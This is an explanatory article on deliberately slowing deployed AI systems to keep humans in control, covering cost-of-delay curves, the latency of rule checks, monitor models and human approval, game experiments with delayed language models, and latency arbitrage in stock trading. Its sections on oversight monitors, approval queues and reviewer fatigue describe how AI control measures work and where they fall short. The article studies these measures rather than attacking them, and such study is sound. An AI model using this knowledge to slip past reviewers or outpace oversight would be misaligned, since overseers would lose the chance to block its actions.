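# Time-critical tasks and the cost of slowing AI systems

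## How the value of a task depends on time

Throttling an AI system means deliberately slowing it by delaying its actions, limiting how many it may take per hour, or making them wait for approval. The aim is to keep people in control by letting them refuse an action before it takes effect, since afterwards they can only clean up. Throttling sacrifices whatever the system would have achieved by acting sooner, and that loss varies enormously between tasks. An assistant that takes an extra hour over a background memo loses almost nothing, but a trading program delayed by a tenth of a second may lose the trade.

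Throttling slows AI systems that are already in use. It is separate from slowing AI development, for instance by pausing the training of more capable models, because a laboratory could pause training while running its existing systems at full speed, or continue training while throttling them. Throttling increases latency, the time between a system receiving information and its action taking effect. A task is time-critical if a short delay removes much or all of the value of a correct action, and latency-tolerant if the result is worth almost as much when the AI's part takes longer.

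### Why slow a machine at all

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the classic argument that people could lose effective control of machines "by the very slowness of our human actions." He observed that machines already acted far faster than people over a limited range of operations. People may therefore understand what a machine is doing only long after it has finished, when criticism can no longer change anything. Wiener compared this to a driver who reacts to a wall after the car has hit it.

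Whether an owner can stop a machine in time depends on how quickly the machine runs compared with how quickly the owner finds out what it is doing, so even a slow machine can do damage. In Wiener's example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner with unsold stock before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener compared the owner to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand because the brain receives no signals about the body's position. An off switch is little help to someone who does not know when to press it, and a delay helps only if the person receives usable information while it lasts.

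Wiener concluded that if a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for people to interfere, whoever starts it had better be sure of the purpose built into it. Throttling tries to restore the chance to interfere. The alternatives, which act during or after the event, have gaps of their own. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by operating software tools), points out that an emergency kill switch works only if someone has specified the triggering events in advance, and that a rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to. A kill switch may therefore fail when an agent is in an unfamiliar situation, and a rollback cannot undo an irreversible action. The same analysis concedes that oversight can undermine the main reason for using agents, which is that they work on their own.

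### The kinds of delay and their size

An operator can attach a fixed delay to each action, cap the rate of actions, or require human approval before the system acts. A system that waits a second before every action and one capped at 3,600 actions an hour can take about the same number in an hour, but the capped system may take all of them in the first minute. Because a cap lets a single action through immediately, it interferes little with an urgent action in an emergency, but it also lets a disastrous action through before anyone has time to review it. It does limit how much damage can accumulate. Such caps are common in practice. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes quotas on running time, calls to other software, and tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). These quotas keep services available under heavy load but somewhat reduce the quality of the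 output.

Systems usually delay an action so that something can check it, and the length of the delay depends on what does the checking. The quickest check is a written rule, such as a ban on reading a certain folder or deleting a certain table. *AgentWall* (2026), a safety layer for agents that run on a user's own computer, took 0.198 milliseconds on average to apply its rules, while the file operations and network calls it guarded typically take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. A delay that short is negligible for nearly any purpose, but a rule catches only what its author foresaw.

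A second AI model can take context into account when checking an action, but this can take seconds. The model-based check in *Parallax* (2026) had a median time of 2.1 seconds, and one check in a hundred took about 4.8 seconds or more. In *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), the agent took 3.75 seconds per step and the reviewing model added 1.57 seconds. The test cases averaged five and a half steps, so review added nearly nine seconds to a job of about 21 seconds. The delay depends heavily on how the check is designed. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which compared safety checks for simulated robots, checks that made one call to a specially trained model took 0.12 to 0.60 seconds per episode, while those that used heavier reasoning or a debate between several models took 7.6 to 22.8 seconds.

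In *SARC*, a design for building legal obligations into agents, Besanson (2026) would avoid model-based checks of this kind, arguing that a second model call doubles the time per step and brings in the same unpredictability the check exists to contain. The extra time was 42 percent in the SAFETY SENTRY measurements, so the objection about speed looks weaker than the one about unpredictability.

Human approval takes minutes to hours. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tracked fixes that coding agents proposed to make software faster. Accepted fixes closed after a median of 1.2 hours and rejected ones after 24.3 hours; about a quarter of the rejections took more than a week. These figures include time when nobody was looking at the proposals. One agent, Devin, closed its own proposals after seven days without activity, often when no human had replied.

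Waiting also grows out of proportion as reviewers approach their limit. Besanson models approval as a queue in which the average wait is

W = P / (cμ − λ)

where c is the number of reviewers, μ the number of requests each can settle per hour, λ the number arriving per hour, and P the probability that a new request finds every reviewer busy. Take a single reviewer who settles 12 requests an hour. If six arrive per hour, a request waits five minutes on average before the reviewer turns to it. At nine per hour the wait is 15 minutes, and at eleven it is 55. The delay that human approval imposes is thus partly a staffing decision. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) builds a pacing rule on this: when the load exceeds what reviewers can sustain, the system must add latency, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

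A longer delay does not guarantee a better check. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a guard which refers everything to a person can be less safe than one which refers less, because routine requests use up the attention needed for dangerous ones. Figures in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) are consistent with this. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 97 percent of its requests for permission. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people caught 13.6 percent of planted dangerous commands, while an automated classifier caught 89 percent. The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic sells the product, and the testers worked in a mock environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, so the human figure may be too low for someone guarding a live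 system, though a gap this large is hard to explain by the setting alone. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

In the same source, users rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans but only 3 percent of its requests to carry out single steps. This suggests that human time is better spent on a few consequential choices, which people seem to scrutinize, than on a stream of small ones, which they seem to approve with little scrutiny. *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026), the most explicit recent proposal to slow agents on purpose, rests on a similar idea. It separates speed, which is output per unit of time, from pace, which is how that speed is spread over time. An agent might work at full speed for most of a job and stop before decisions that would be hard to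 undo. For example, an agent might pick a software component and then build and test several others on top of it. A developer who waits to review the finished work can't reject that choice without heavy rework, but one who steps in too early may not yet know enough to choose. The paper therefore counts attention, time and rework together as the burden of a pause, and it notes that some oversight, such as monitoring the agent as it works, doesn't require slowing it. The proposal and its research agenda draw on a review of 20 sources on slow software development, and nobody has yet measured whether pauses placed this way improve the result.

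### The cost of a delay

Let V(t) be the value of an action completed at time t. If a throttle adds a delay d, the action finishes at t + d, and the delay costs

L(d) = V(t) − V(t + d).

Plotting V against completion time gives a cost-of-delay curve. Engineers of real-time systems, which must respond in time, call these curves time/utility functions. According to *History of the Time/Utility Function, Utility Accrual Paradigm*, E. Douglas Jensen devised them in 1975 to schedule the work of a missile-defense radar, and Jensen, Douglas Locke and Hide Tokuda published the main public paper in 1985. They treated the deadline as one shape among many. Four shapes cover most cases.

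| Curve | Value of finishing at time t | Cost of a delay d |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | v at any time | 0 |
| Gradual decline | v − kt | kd, until no value remains |
| Hard deadline at D | v up to D, then 0 | 0 if t + d is no later than D; otherwise v |
| Finishing before a rival, who finishes at R | v if t is earlier than R, otherwise 0 | v × the probability that R falls between t and t + d |

Cataloguing an archive is worth the same whenever it is done. A new drug loses value gradually as it is delayed, because patients go without it. An interceptor has a deadline, since it must reach a missile before the missile lands. A trade on a mispriced stock is worth making only until someone else makes it. Stopping an intruder in a computer network involves both a deadline and a competitor, because the defender is competing with the intruder, whose actions set the deadline.

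The row for rivals differs from the others. Suppose winning is worth 100 and the rival is equally likely to finish at any moment in the ten seconds after one's own system would. A two-second delay then reduces the expected value by 20. If a rule imposes the same delay on the rival, R also moves by two seconds, the order of finish stays the same, and the delay loses nothing. The system's speed here is relative speed, meaning that it is valuable only because it is greater than the rival's. Competitors may therefore lose nothing by slowing down together, even if slowing down alone would ruin each of them, provided someone can enforce the delay on all of them.

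Real curves are less tidy than those in the table. *Real-Time Scheduling* (2025), a TU Dresden lecture, classifies deadlines by what happens after a miss. A result is still useful after a soft deadline and worthless after a firm one, while missing a hard deadline is potentially catastrophic. The table's hard deadline, a step down to zero, would be firm in the lecture's terms. Where a miss does harm, the curve drops below zero and the delay loses more than the action's full value. *A Utility Accrual Scheduling Algorithm for Real-Time Activities*, by Li, Wu and colleagues, gives the example of a late course correction for an interceptor, where it is better to drop the correction and calculate again from fresh data. Approvals can become outdated in the same way, which is a reason for them to expire. In Besanson's worked example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to 600 seconds for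 a manager, and the system treats no response as a refusal.

The curve may also rise. *Time/Utility Functions*, Jensen's own account, includes tasks whose result improves the longer they run, such as a search. Delay adds value to these tasks, so L(d) is negative, but only if the system can keep working during the delay instead of sitting idle in a queue.

### Slack

When a task has a hard deadline, a delay matters only if it exceeds the slack, which is the time left before the deadline after allowing for detection, decision and action. Suppose a system must respond to a fault within 60 seconds. It needs 20 seconds to detect the fault, 5 to decide what to do and 15 to do it, which leaves 20 seconds of slack. Adding a 10-second check moves completion to 50 seconds and the response keeps its full value, but a 30-second check moves completion to 70 seconds, when the response is worth nothing.

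At the measured delays, a rule check would use a negligible part of the slack in this example, and one review by a second model, at about two seconds, would fit easily. But every step uses some of the same slack, and at 1.57 seconds a review, a response with 13 separately reviewed steps would exceed it. Human approval with a five-minute queue would take far too long. Averages can also mislead. If detection usually takes 20 seconds but takes 35 on a bad day, the slack that day is 5 seconds, and a 10-second check that is usually harmless makes the response too late.

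When there is too little time for a person to approve an action, the person can decide in advance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes that an accountable person define a class of pre-authorized actions, such as cutting off a computer that is leaking data, that a security system may take at machine speed under stated conditions. The class includes only actions that the organization can reverse in tolerable time. The system needs approval for any other action, even if the approval would come too late. Because people judge types of cases in advance rather than each case as it arises, the arrangement is only as good as the conditions they write.

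*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that many deployed agents did not need to respond quickly. In its survey, 66 percent of deployed agents could take minutes or longer to respond, and 17 percent had no set limit. Of 20 systems that the researchers studied through interviews, only five needed to respond in real time, and some of the others ran in hourly or overnight batches. Users compared the agents with human staff, and an agent that needed several minutes was still about ten times faster than the staff. However, the sample probably overstates how much delay AI tasks can tolerate, because agents at that time were slow and companies used them where slowness did not matter. As models get faster, companies may give them jobs with less room for delay.

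### Why speed has value

The curves describe how value falls with time. In *There Is Plenty of Time at the Bottom* (2019), Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, analyzed what happens when computers shorten the time that processes take. He attributed the fall in value to productivity, timeliness, competition, early discovery and feedback control.

Throttling a system to half its speed halves its productivity, or output per hour, but its owner can often make up the loss by paying for a second copy. Spending more helps much less with timeliness. A weather forecast has to arrive before the weather, and if one computer needs two days to produce tomorrow's forecast, ten computers will not finish it by tonight unless the work can be divided among them. When systems compete, the value of a task depends on speed relative to rivals, so even a fast system may be worthless if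 another is faster. An earlier discovery brings benefits for longer and gives other work something to build on, so its value falls steadily with delay but is seldom lost entirely.

The least familiar of the five is feedback control, in which a controller, such as a thermostat or a pilot, repeatedly measures an error and corrects it. Delay matters more if the error grows by itself between corrections. An error that doubles every second is eight times as large after three seconds, and the correction that would have been enough at the start is no longer enough. A slower controller is less accurate up to some threshold, and beyond it control fails altogether. The danger Wiener described is this same problem with a person as the slow controller. Speed can therefore be an argument both for and against fast machines. A fast machine may be the only thing able to keep another fast process in check,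 but Sandberg lists loss of control among the risks of speeding things up. Sandberg also cautions that quick decisions may rest on little data, so some of the apparent value of speed is illusory.

### The critical path

Many tasks are part of a larger project, and delaying one of them delays the project only if it lengthens the critical path, the chain of steps that determines the project's total duration. Suppose a laboratory can begin a 30-day test once it has an AI analysis that takes two days and a delivery of materials that takes ten. If the analysis and delivery start at the same time, the project takes 40 days. If the AI runs five times slower, the analysis takes ten days, but the project still takes 40 because the materials take ten days to arrive anyway.

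If the materials are already available, the analysis lies on the critical path. The project takes 32 days at full speed and 40 with the throttled AI, an increase of a quarter. In general, if the AI's work makes up a fraction f of the critical path and a throttle makes it k times slower, the total time is multiplied by 1 + f(k − 1). Here f is one sixteenth and k is five. Even a fivefold slowdown can therefore do only modest harm where laboratory work or clinical trials take up most of the critical path.

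When other steps get faster, the AI's work takes up a larger share of the critical path, and a throttle that used to be harmless can start to delay the project. The share can also shrink. Reichel and colleagues cite practitioners who hold that the bottleneck in software is understanding and debugging code, and that writing it faster does not remove it. If they are right, making an agent wait for its reviewers adds little delay, since the reviewers were already setting the pace. A well-placed pause can even shorten the project by preventing days of rework, but a calculation that considers one action at a time will miss that saving.

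Whether people can throttle a system without doing much harm depends first on what sets its deadline. For an interceptor, it is the missile's flight time; for a network under attack, it is the attacker's speed; and for a policy memo, it may be only the date of a meeting. It also depends on how much slack the deadline leaves, on bad days as well as average ones, and on who could enforce a limit. A company can throttle its own system whenever it likes. But where the value of speed lies in being faster than rivals, a delay does little harm only if someone with authority over all the rivals imposes it on each of them, and attackers will not submit to that authority.

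## Experiments that slow AI systems in games

The effect of a delay is easiest to measure in games, because researchers can pause a game while an AI system decides, which nobody can do with a stock market or a cyberattack. Researchers can give the system the same task twice, once with these pauses and once without, and the difference between the two scores is the loss that a cost-of-delay curve describes.

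Researchers first slowed game-playing programs to make them fairer opponents. *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) presented agents for a fighting game that reacted in 33 milliseconds, while people need more than 200, and critics complained that such reflexes were unrealistic. *At Human Speed* (2018) responded by training agents from the start with a delay before their actions took effect. The best-known attempt to slow a language model did not train the model with a delay, and this affected the results.

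### A slowed model in StarCraft II

In 2024 Lester Leong added artificial delay to a language model playing StarCraft II, a strategy game in which both sides gather minerals, construct buildings and train armies without taking turns. Leong had earlier proposed running advanced AI on forms of computing that nobody could speed up past a certain limit, in the hope that weaker overseers could keep up with a more intelligent system. He intended the test as a first look at how much ability an AI system loses when it is slowed.

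A text interface summarized the state of the game for GPT-3.5, a long-outdated OpenAI model. The model replied with an analysis and a list of orders, such as training a worker or constructing a building. It took 6.153 seconds on average to respond. Leong delayed each response further without changing the model, and ran ten games at each delay setting against the weakest built-in opponent, a simple rule-based program.

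| Added delay | Average time per response | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 seconds | 10 of 10 |
| 100% | 12.3 seconds | 10 of 10 |
| 200% | 18.5 seconds | 9 of 10 |
| 300% | 24.6 seconds | 7 of 10 |
| 400% | 30.8 seconds | 2 of 10 |
| 500% | 36.9 seconds | 0 of 10 |

Tripling the response time lost one game in ten. Doubling it again lost all the others.

The curve starts flat because the agent could tolerate some delay. The game carried out the agent's orders from a queue, so its side stayed busy while the model composed the next reply, and the opponent was too weak to take advantage of a late reply. A narrow win also counts the same as a large one, so the first delays could shrink the agent's lead without changing the result.

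Once the opponent was destroying buildings faster than the agent could replace them, the losses compounded, because each lost building left the agent with fewer ways to train defenders. By the time the agent issued its next list of orders, the battle had already changed. Nearly 14 minutes into one game, the agent had more than 12,000 unspent minerals but only one building that could train soldiers, and its army consisted of 32 workers. The model's analysis correctly called for more of these buildings, but the agent still lost the battle, which is the failure of feedback control that Sandberg described.

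Ten games per setting are too few to locate the drop precisely. Seven wins in ten are compatible with a true win rate from about 35 to 93 percent, though the fall from ten wins to none is too large to attribute to chance. The flat part of the curve also depends on the opponent. When the game waited for each response, GPT-3.5 won about half its games against a much stronger built-in opponent. With the clock running and no artificial delay, it won none, even though the same six-second response time had done no harm against the weaker opponent.

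In fighting games, one can calculate exactly how much delay prevents a player from answering an attack. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a research version of a simple fighting game, does this for each attack. An attack takes a fixed number of frames to start up, when the other player can block it, and a fixed number to recover, when the other player can punish it. A player whose delay fits inside one of these windows can respond. As the delay grows, the response first depends on timing and then becomes impossible. An extra frame of delay may therefore make no difference, or it may remove the only defense against an attack.

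The same pattern appears when researchers speed up the game instead of slowing the model. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used three games: crossing a busy road, steering a snake toward food, and cooking with a partner. The games moved one step each time the model had generated a set number of tokens, which is a good stand-in for time because each token takes almost equally long to generate. One agent, running the DeepSeek R1 model, always finished its reasoning before acting. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.92 with 32,000 tokens per step, 0.77 with 16,000, 0.11 with 8,000 and 0.05 with 4,000. The first halving removed about a sixth of the score and the second removed most of the rest, presumably because the model's reasoning no longer fitted into a step.

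Wen and colleagues repeated the comparison in real time, with one step every six minutes, and the same agent scored 0.12, 0.04 and 0 in the three games. Six minutes per move is slower than most human chess. A task can evidently be time-critical for a system at a pace that people would find leisurely, because time pressure depends on how long the system takes relative to how fast its surroundings change.

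### Had the model learned to play slowly?

A commenter on the StarCraft test objected that it confused the effects of being slow with those of being unprepared. GPT-3.5 had never learned to play at a sixth of its usual pace, so it kept giving the orders of a quick player. A player who expected to be slow might, for instance, rely on base defenses that fire without orders and concentrate on the economy and long-term strategy. The commenter compared the slowed model to a chess engine that starts without its queen and plays worse than it could because it was not trained on such positions.

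If the objection is right, slowing a system removes less ability than the curve indicates. A throttled system would then stay more useful than expected, but throttling would also be a less reliable way to weaken a dangerous system, since tests on unprepared systems would make slowed systems look safer than they are. The commenter suggested training simple agents from scratch at many different speeds and comparing them.

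Leong replied that the objection might hold for systems whose skill comes mostly from training, but perhaps not for later models that reason at length before they act. Such a model could work out that it was too slow and change its strategy without practice. Leong still expected these models to be the most vulnerable to a slowdown, because more of their ability comes from thinking during the task. The reply is a reason to repeat the test with better models, but it does little to defend the original curve, since GPT-3.5 did not reason that way.

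Two years later, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, ran an experiment close to the one the commenter had asked for. They trained a small language model to play Snake and Frogger, a game in which a frog must cross lanes of traffic. They trained one version on games that paused while it reasoned, and another on games that kept moving, slowly at first and then faster. The second version received each new state of the game while it was still reasoning. They then tested both versions at several paces, from 400 tokens per step down to 50.

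When the pace rose from slowest to fastest, the version trained without a clock lost at least 97 percent of its reward. The version trained against the clock lost 18 percent on the kinds of task it had practiced and 31 percent on a new kind. On an unfamiliar Frogger task, the version trained without a clock made no reasoning errors at any pace, but it lost every game at the fastest pace because the traffic moved while it was reasoning. The version trained against the clock won 69 percent of those games.

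A third version had to stop reasoning and act when its tokens for the step ran out. It was never late, but it won only 24 percent of the same games, and all its losses came from bad decisions. Learning when a situation called for a quick move and when it allowed more thought helped much more.

These results support the commenter. When an unprepared system is tested, most of the measured loss may come from its lack of preparation. But the results don't settle the question for throttling, because the games were simple and the model was small and coped with time pressure partly by thinking less. A system under a fixed throttle can't cope that way. The operator holds its action for the full delay however quickly it decides, so it can only plan around the delay.

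*FootsiesGym* comes closer to that situation because its delay is fixed. It compared a policy trained with delayed actions to one trained without delay. The delayed policy did worse against an opponent that moved at random, but it almost always beat an opponent that did nothing, whereas the undelayed policy was brittle. Practice with a fixed delay seems to produce a different style of play with its own strengths, which is roughly what the commenter predicted.

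### Strong and slow against weak and fast

An operator often has to choose between a capable model and a weaker but faster one. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two such models on RealtimeBench, a set of 180 tasks in six kinds of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI reasoning model, took 19 seconds per response. Jev, a model designed to pick quickly from a list of options, took 0.52 seconds. Both received written descriptions of the game, which continued under the previous command until the next response arrived. Scores measure progress toward a target for each game, with 100 for reaching it.

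| Clock | GPT-6.1-sol | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Paused during each response | 43.9 | 28.3 |
| Live | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| 1.5 times live speed | 1.5 | 10.9 |
| Twice live speed | 1.5 | 6.6 |

GPT-6.1-sol, the slower model, did better than Jev in five of the six kinds of game when the games were paused. When the clock was running, GPT-6.1-sol lost 97 percent of its score and Jev lost about half, which put Jev ahead. In Snake, which advances every two thirds of a second, the snake had typically moved about 21 times before GPT-6.1-sol answered.

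Running the game twice as fast is much like making the player twice as slow. Doubling the speed halved Jev's score but made almost no difference to GPT-6.1-sol's, which had little room to fall. So the curve can be flat at the bottom as well as at the top, because a throttle also has little effect on a system that is already far too slow for its task. An operator who tested a throttle only on such a system would wrongly conclude that delay was harmless.

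Speed alone did not guarantee a high score either. Two other models in the comparison answered in about 0.4 seconds, faster than Jev, but scored 4.4 and 1.7. The best live score without extra help was 16.6, from a model that took 0.82 seconds. All these scores are low, so the live games were hard for every model, not just the slow ones.

More capable models also have this problem. *LOLPlay* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, on tasks in the online battle game League of Legends. At a low setting for reasoning effort, the model took 7.47 seconds per response and completed 25 percent of the tasks. At a high setting, it took 16.67 seconds and completed 16.7 percent. The setting changes the reasoning as well as the delay, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time. But more reasoning would normally be expected to help, so the model probably did worse because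 it had time for only 27 responses per attempt instead of 44.

When a game runs fast enough, a simple rule-based bot can outplay a large model. In *ROAR*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had agents work together to collect coins in an arena where gun turrets fired at them. When the game waited for every move, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.78 out of 1 and a rule-based bot scored 0.33. When the game advanced every 40 milliseconds, the bot scored 0.34 and Gemini scored 0.04. Gemini needed more than three seconds per decision, during which the game advanced about 80 times. Adding a memory and several rounds of reasoning improved Gemini's play when the game waited, but worsened it at the fastest speed because the additions nearly doubled its response time.

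### Doing the slow thinking beforehand

GPT-6.1-sol played well when it had time, so Pan and colleagues had it teach Jev between games to make use of its reasoning without delaying play.

The teacher first studied recordings of Jev's failures. It then returned to saved moments from those games and tried other moves with the clock paused or slowed, to find what would have worked. It drafted instructions from these trials, and revised them after Jev tried them at live speed. The researchers then tested Jev with the new instructions on a separate set of tasks and adopted the instructions only if the score rose. Jev acted alone during the games. In Mario, for example, it learned to release the jump button before starting another jump. In Snake, it learned to keep an escape route open and not to chase food into a dead end.

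After two rounds, Jev's average score had risen from 13.51 to 24.19, with gains in all six kinds of game. The whole process cost about $24 in fees for the two models. The instructions also helped models that had not been used to write them. One, StartLux 4B, went from 12.22 to 25.05, though a larger model from the same family got worse at two of the games.

Practice improved Jev's score more than reflection did. When the teacher wrote instructions from the recordings alone, Jev scored 13.08 after one round, no better than before. Adding the teacher's experiments raised the score to 14.14, and adding Jev's own trials as well raised it to 19.35. A slow model that only reviews past failures may be unable to identify which of its ideas would have worked at speed.

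Slow thinking therefore keeps some of its value if it happens before the event. Pre-authorized actions rest on the same principle. A person could also read and correct written instructions without time pressure, so an operator could throttle the teacher heavily, or require human approval for each new set of instructions, without slowing any move in the game. But the person would be checking only the rules, not the moves that follow from them. Pan and colleagues warn that instructions can pass on a teacher's errors, which a fast model may then repeat many times before anyone intervenes.

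Preparation also has limits. Even with its instructions, Jev scored only a little over half as much as GPT-6.1-sol did with the games paused. The method requires returning to a saved moment and trying again, which is easy in a game but often impossible when actions are physical or irreversible.

A slow model can also run alongside a fast one. Wen and colleagues combined a planner that reasoned without interruption with a quick model that had to act at every step and could read the planner's unfinished thoughts. As the time per step fell from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, the pair's average score fell from 0.90 to 0.58. The planner's score when it ran alone fell to 0.05, and the quick model's stayed at 0.39. A plan can stay useful for several steps after the situation it describes has changed, as long as something faster handles the details. This suggests that the effect of throttling can depend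 as much on which part of a system is delayed as on how long the delay lasts.

### Delay against a rival

A Snake player only has to turn before it hits a wall, but a trader's or fighter's success also depends on how fast it is compared with its opponents. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, studied this with HFTBench, a simulation of high-frequency trading, and the arcade game Street Fighter. They made models faster by storing each model's numbers with fewer bits. A moderate reduction does little harm to the model's answers, but a drastic one ruins them.

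In HFTBench, a model with 14 billion parameters earned 17.20 percent in a day when it took 1,302 milliseconds per decision, and 23.14 percent when it took 801. The slower run used 16-bit numbers and the faster one 8-bit numbers, so speed was not the only difference, though 8-bit versions usually answer almost as well. Further compressing a fifth of the model's layers cut the time to 713 milliseconds and raised the return to 26.52 percent. Compression beyond that point worsened the model's decisions by more than the added speed could offset. The return fell to 12.93 percent at 623 milliseconds, and at 558 the model no longer worked at all.

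Weaker models with half as many parameters were even faster, taking 386 to 619 milliseconds, but all of them lost money, and the slowest lost the least. Switching to a smaller model to meet a speed target could therefore do more harm than the delay would have.

Under HFTBench's fixed penalty for delay, the best choice was neither the fastest model nor the most precise version of the strongest one. These returns don't show what half a second is worth in a real market, which would require data from real exchanges, because the benchmark's rules set the penalty in advance. When an opportunity appears, the simulated exchange ranks the agents by response time and gives slower agents worse prices on a linear scale, so a model that makes the same decision later has to earn less. The simulation also covers only two stocks on a single day, and daily returns of this size are far outside ordinary trading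 experience.

In Street Fighter, a model with 3 billion parameters that took 222 milliseconds per move won 72.5 percent of its matches against a 16-bit version of itself that took 349. The two were otherwise nearly equal, so an advantage of about an eighth of a second was enough to win most matches. But the game accepts only about five actions per second, so responding in less than 200 milliseconds brings no further benefit. A model with half as many parameters that answered in 142 milliseconds did badly because its moves were poor, and a rule requiring every player to take at least 200 milliseconds per move would not have made it do worse.

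*OmniGameArena* (2026) tested what happens when both sides are slow. It paused the game while each model responded, then advanced the game by the response time before applying the action. In two-player matches, each side took about 18 actions instead of about 42, and many games ended as low-scoring draws. The ranking of the models mostly stayed the same, as one would expect when both sides are delayed. The delay still hurts the better player, because its lead shrinks and chance decides more of the games.

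Time pressure hurts some models more than others, depending on how quickly they respond. In Wang and colleagues' contests where each agent fought for itself, Gemini's score fell from 0.82 in the waiting game to 0.54 at the fastest clock. It lost much more in the cooperative game, where it had no slow opponents to benefit from. Two small models scored slightly higher at the fastest clock, probably because their strongest opponents had become worse, which suggests that slowing only the leading models helps the rest.

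### From games to real tasks

The length of delay at which a game agent fails is a poor guide to other tasks, because it can change with the pace of the game and the strength of the opponent, both of which the designers chose. Other tasks with a deadline or an opponent may still show the same pattern, in which a delay does little harm until the spare time runs out, and then a small additional delay can cause almost total failure. An operator who tries a modest throttle and sees no harm has therefore learned little about the effect of a larger one, or of the same throttle against a stronger opponent.

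Experiments with games also can't show how common time-critical tasks are, because researchers picked games in which delay matters and left out tasks in which it matters little, such as cataloguing an archive. The survey of deployed agents described earlier is better evidence on that question.

Much of the loss in a game comes from what happens while the system waits. In Snake, for example, the snake keeps moving in its last direction until it hits something. Designers of real systems can often choose a safer default, such as stopping a machine or holding a payment, so the same delay may do far less damage. Sometimes no safe default exists because doing nothing lets the harm happen, as when a missile is on its way.

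Finally, these experiments measure how much slowing an agent hurts its performance, but not how much the added time helps prevent harm. In none of them did a person or another system use that time to check the agent's moves and block bad ones. A throttle that lowers a system's score by a tenth may be worthwhile if the pause prevents a disaster, but not if the reviewer approves everything. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to include moves that do lasting damage among the agent's options and give a reviewer the power to block them.

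## Stock trading and the exchanges that delay orders

The HFTBench simulation fixed in advance how much a late trader would lose. Researchers can measure that loss on real exchanges, because exchanges log messages to the microsecond (a millionth of a second). Several exchanges have also deliberately delayed orders while their competitors did not, which provides live-market evidence on throttling.

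### How a fast trader profits from an outdated quote

A stock exchange keeps a list of offers to buy and sell each share. Firms called market makers post both kinds. A market maker might offer to buy a share at $9.99 and sell it at $10.01. If investors accept both offers, it earns the two-cent gap, called the bid-ask spread. Each offer, or quote, stays on the list until someone accepts it or the market maker cancels it. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in the order they arrive.

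Suppose the price of a closely related investment jumps on another exchange, and everyone watching can tell that the share is now worth $10.11. The market maker's offer to sell at $10.01 is out of date, so the market maker sends a message to cancel it while other firms send orders to buy. If an order to buy arrives before the cancellation, its sender gains ten cents a share at the market maker's expense. Buying at an outdated price in this way is called latency arbitrage, or sniping.

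All the firms saw the same price move, so the sniper needs no secret information or better judgment. Budish (2023), in *Viewpoint*, a talk on market design, gives the odds for N equally fast firms, one of which is the market maker that posted the quote. The market maker avoids a loss only if its message happens to arrive first, so it loses with probability (N − 1)/N. Against four rivals, it loses four times in five.

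Firms pay a great deal to improve these odds. In 2010, Spread Networks finished a nearly straight fiber-optic cable between New York and Chicago, at an estimated cost of $300 million. It cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013) reports that within three years, microwave links had cut the trip to 8.5 milliseconds and made the cable obsolete.

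### Measuring the races

Ordinary market data show quotes and completed trades, so they contain the winner of each race but not the losers. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) instead uses the messages that traders send to an exchange, including those that fail, such as an order that arrives after the quote has gone or a cancellation that arrives after someone has taken the quote. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority used its legal powers to obtain the messages from the London Stock Exchange. There were about 2.2 billion of them, covering 350 large companies over 43 trading days between August and October 2015.

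The researchers counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same quote, at least one of them tried to take it, and one succeeded while another failed. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first. The time window for this averaged about 200 microseconds and never exceeded 500.

The average company in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest British shares, had 537 races a day, or roughly one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, and the median margin was 46 microseconds. All the races in a typical FTSE 100 share took up a total of 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for about 22 percent of the volume. Coincidence can't explain this many races, because if messages arrived at random, even the longest window would catch only three or four such pairs per share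 per day.

The average race was worth about £2, and the winner lost money in about a fifth of races, judged by the price a second later. Six firms won 82 percent of all races. Snipers won about nine races in ten, and firms cancelling their own quotes won the rest. When firms outside the top six had quotes at stake, they tried to cancel during the race less than 8 percent of the time. Aquilina and colleagues suggest that these firms usually learned that a quote was out of date only after someone had taken it.

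Races are frequent, so their small profits added up to 0.42 basis points of all trading volume (a basis point is a hundredth of one percent). As a share of trading outside the races, which is closer to what ordinary investors do, they came to 0.53 basis points. At that rate, an investor who trades £100,000 of shares pays about £5 because of latency arbitrage. The total cost of trading was about 3.2 basis points, measured by how far trade prices were from the middle of the spread. Ending the races would therefore make trading about 17 percent cheaper, provided that competition forced market makers to pass on the whole saving.

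The researchers also extended the estimate to stock markets worldwide and got about $5 billion a year, or between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion depending on how long a window they allowed for a race. This total is much less certain than the London figures because it assumes that nine weeks on one exchange in 2015 are representative of every other market.

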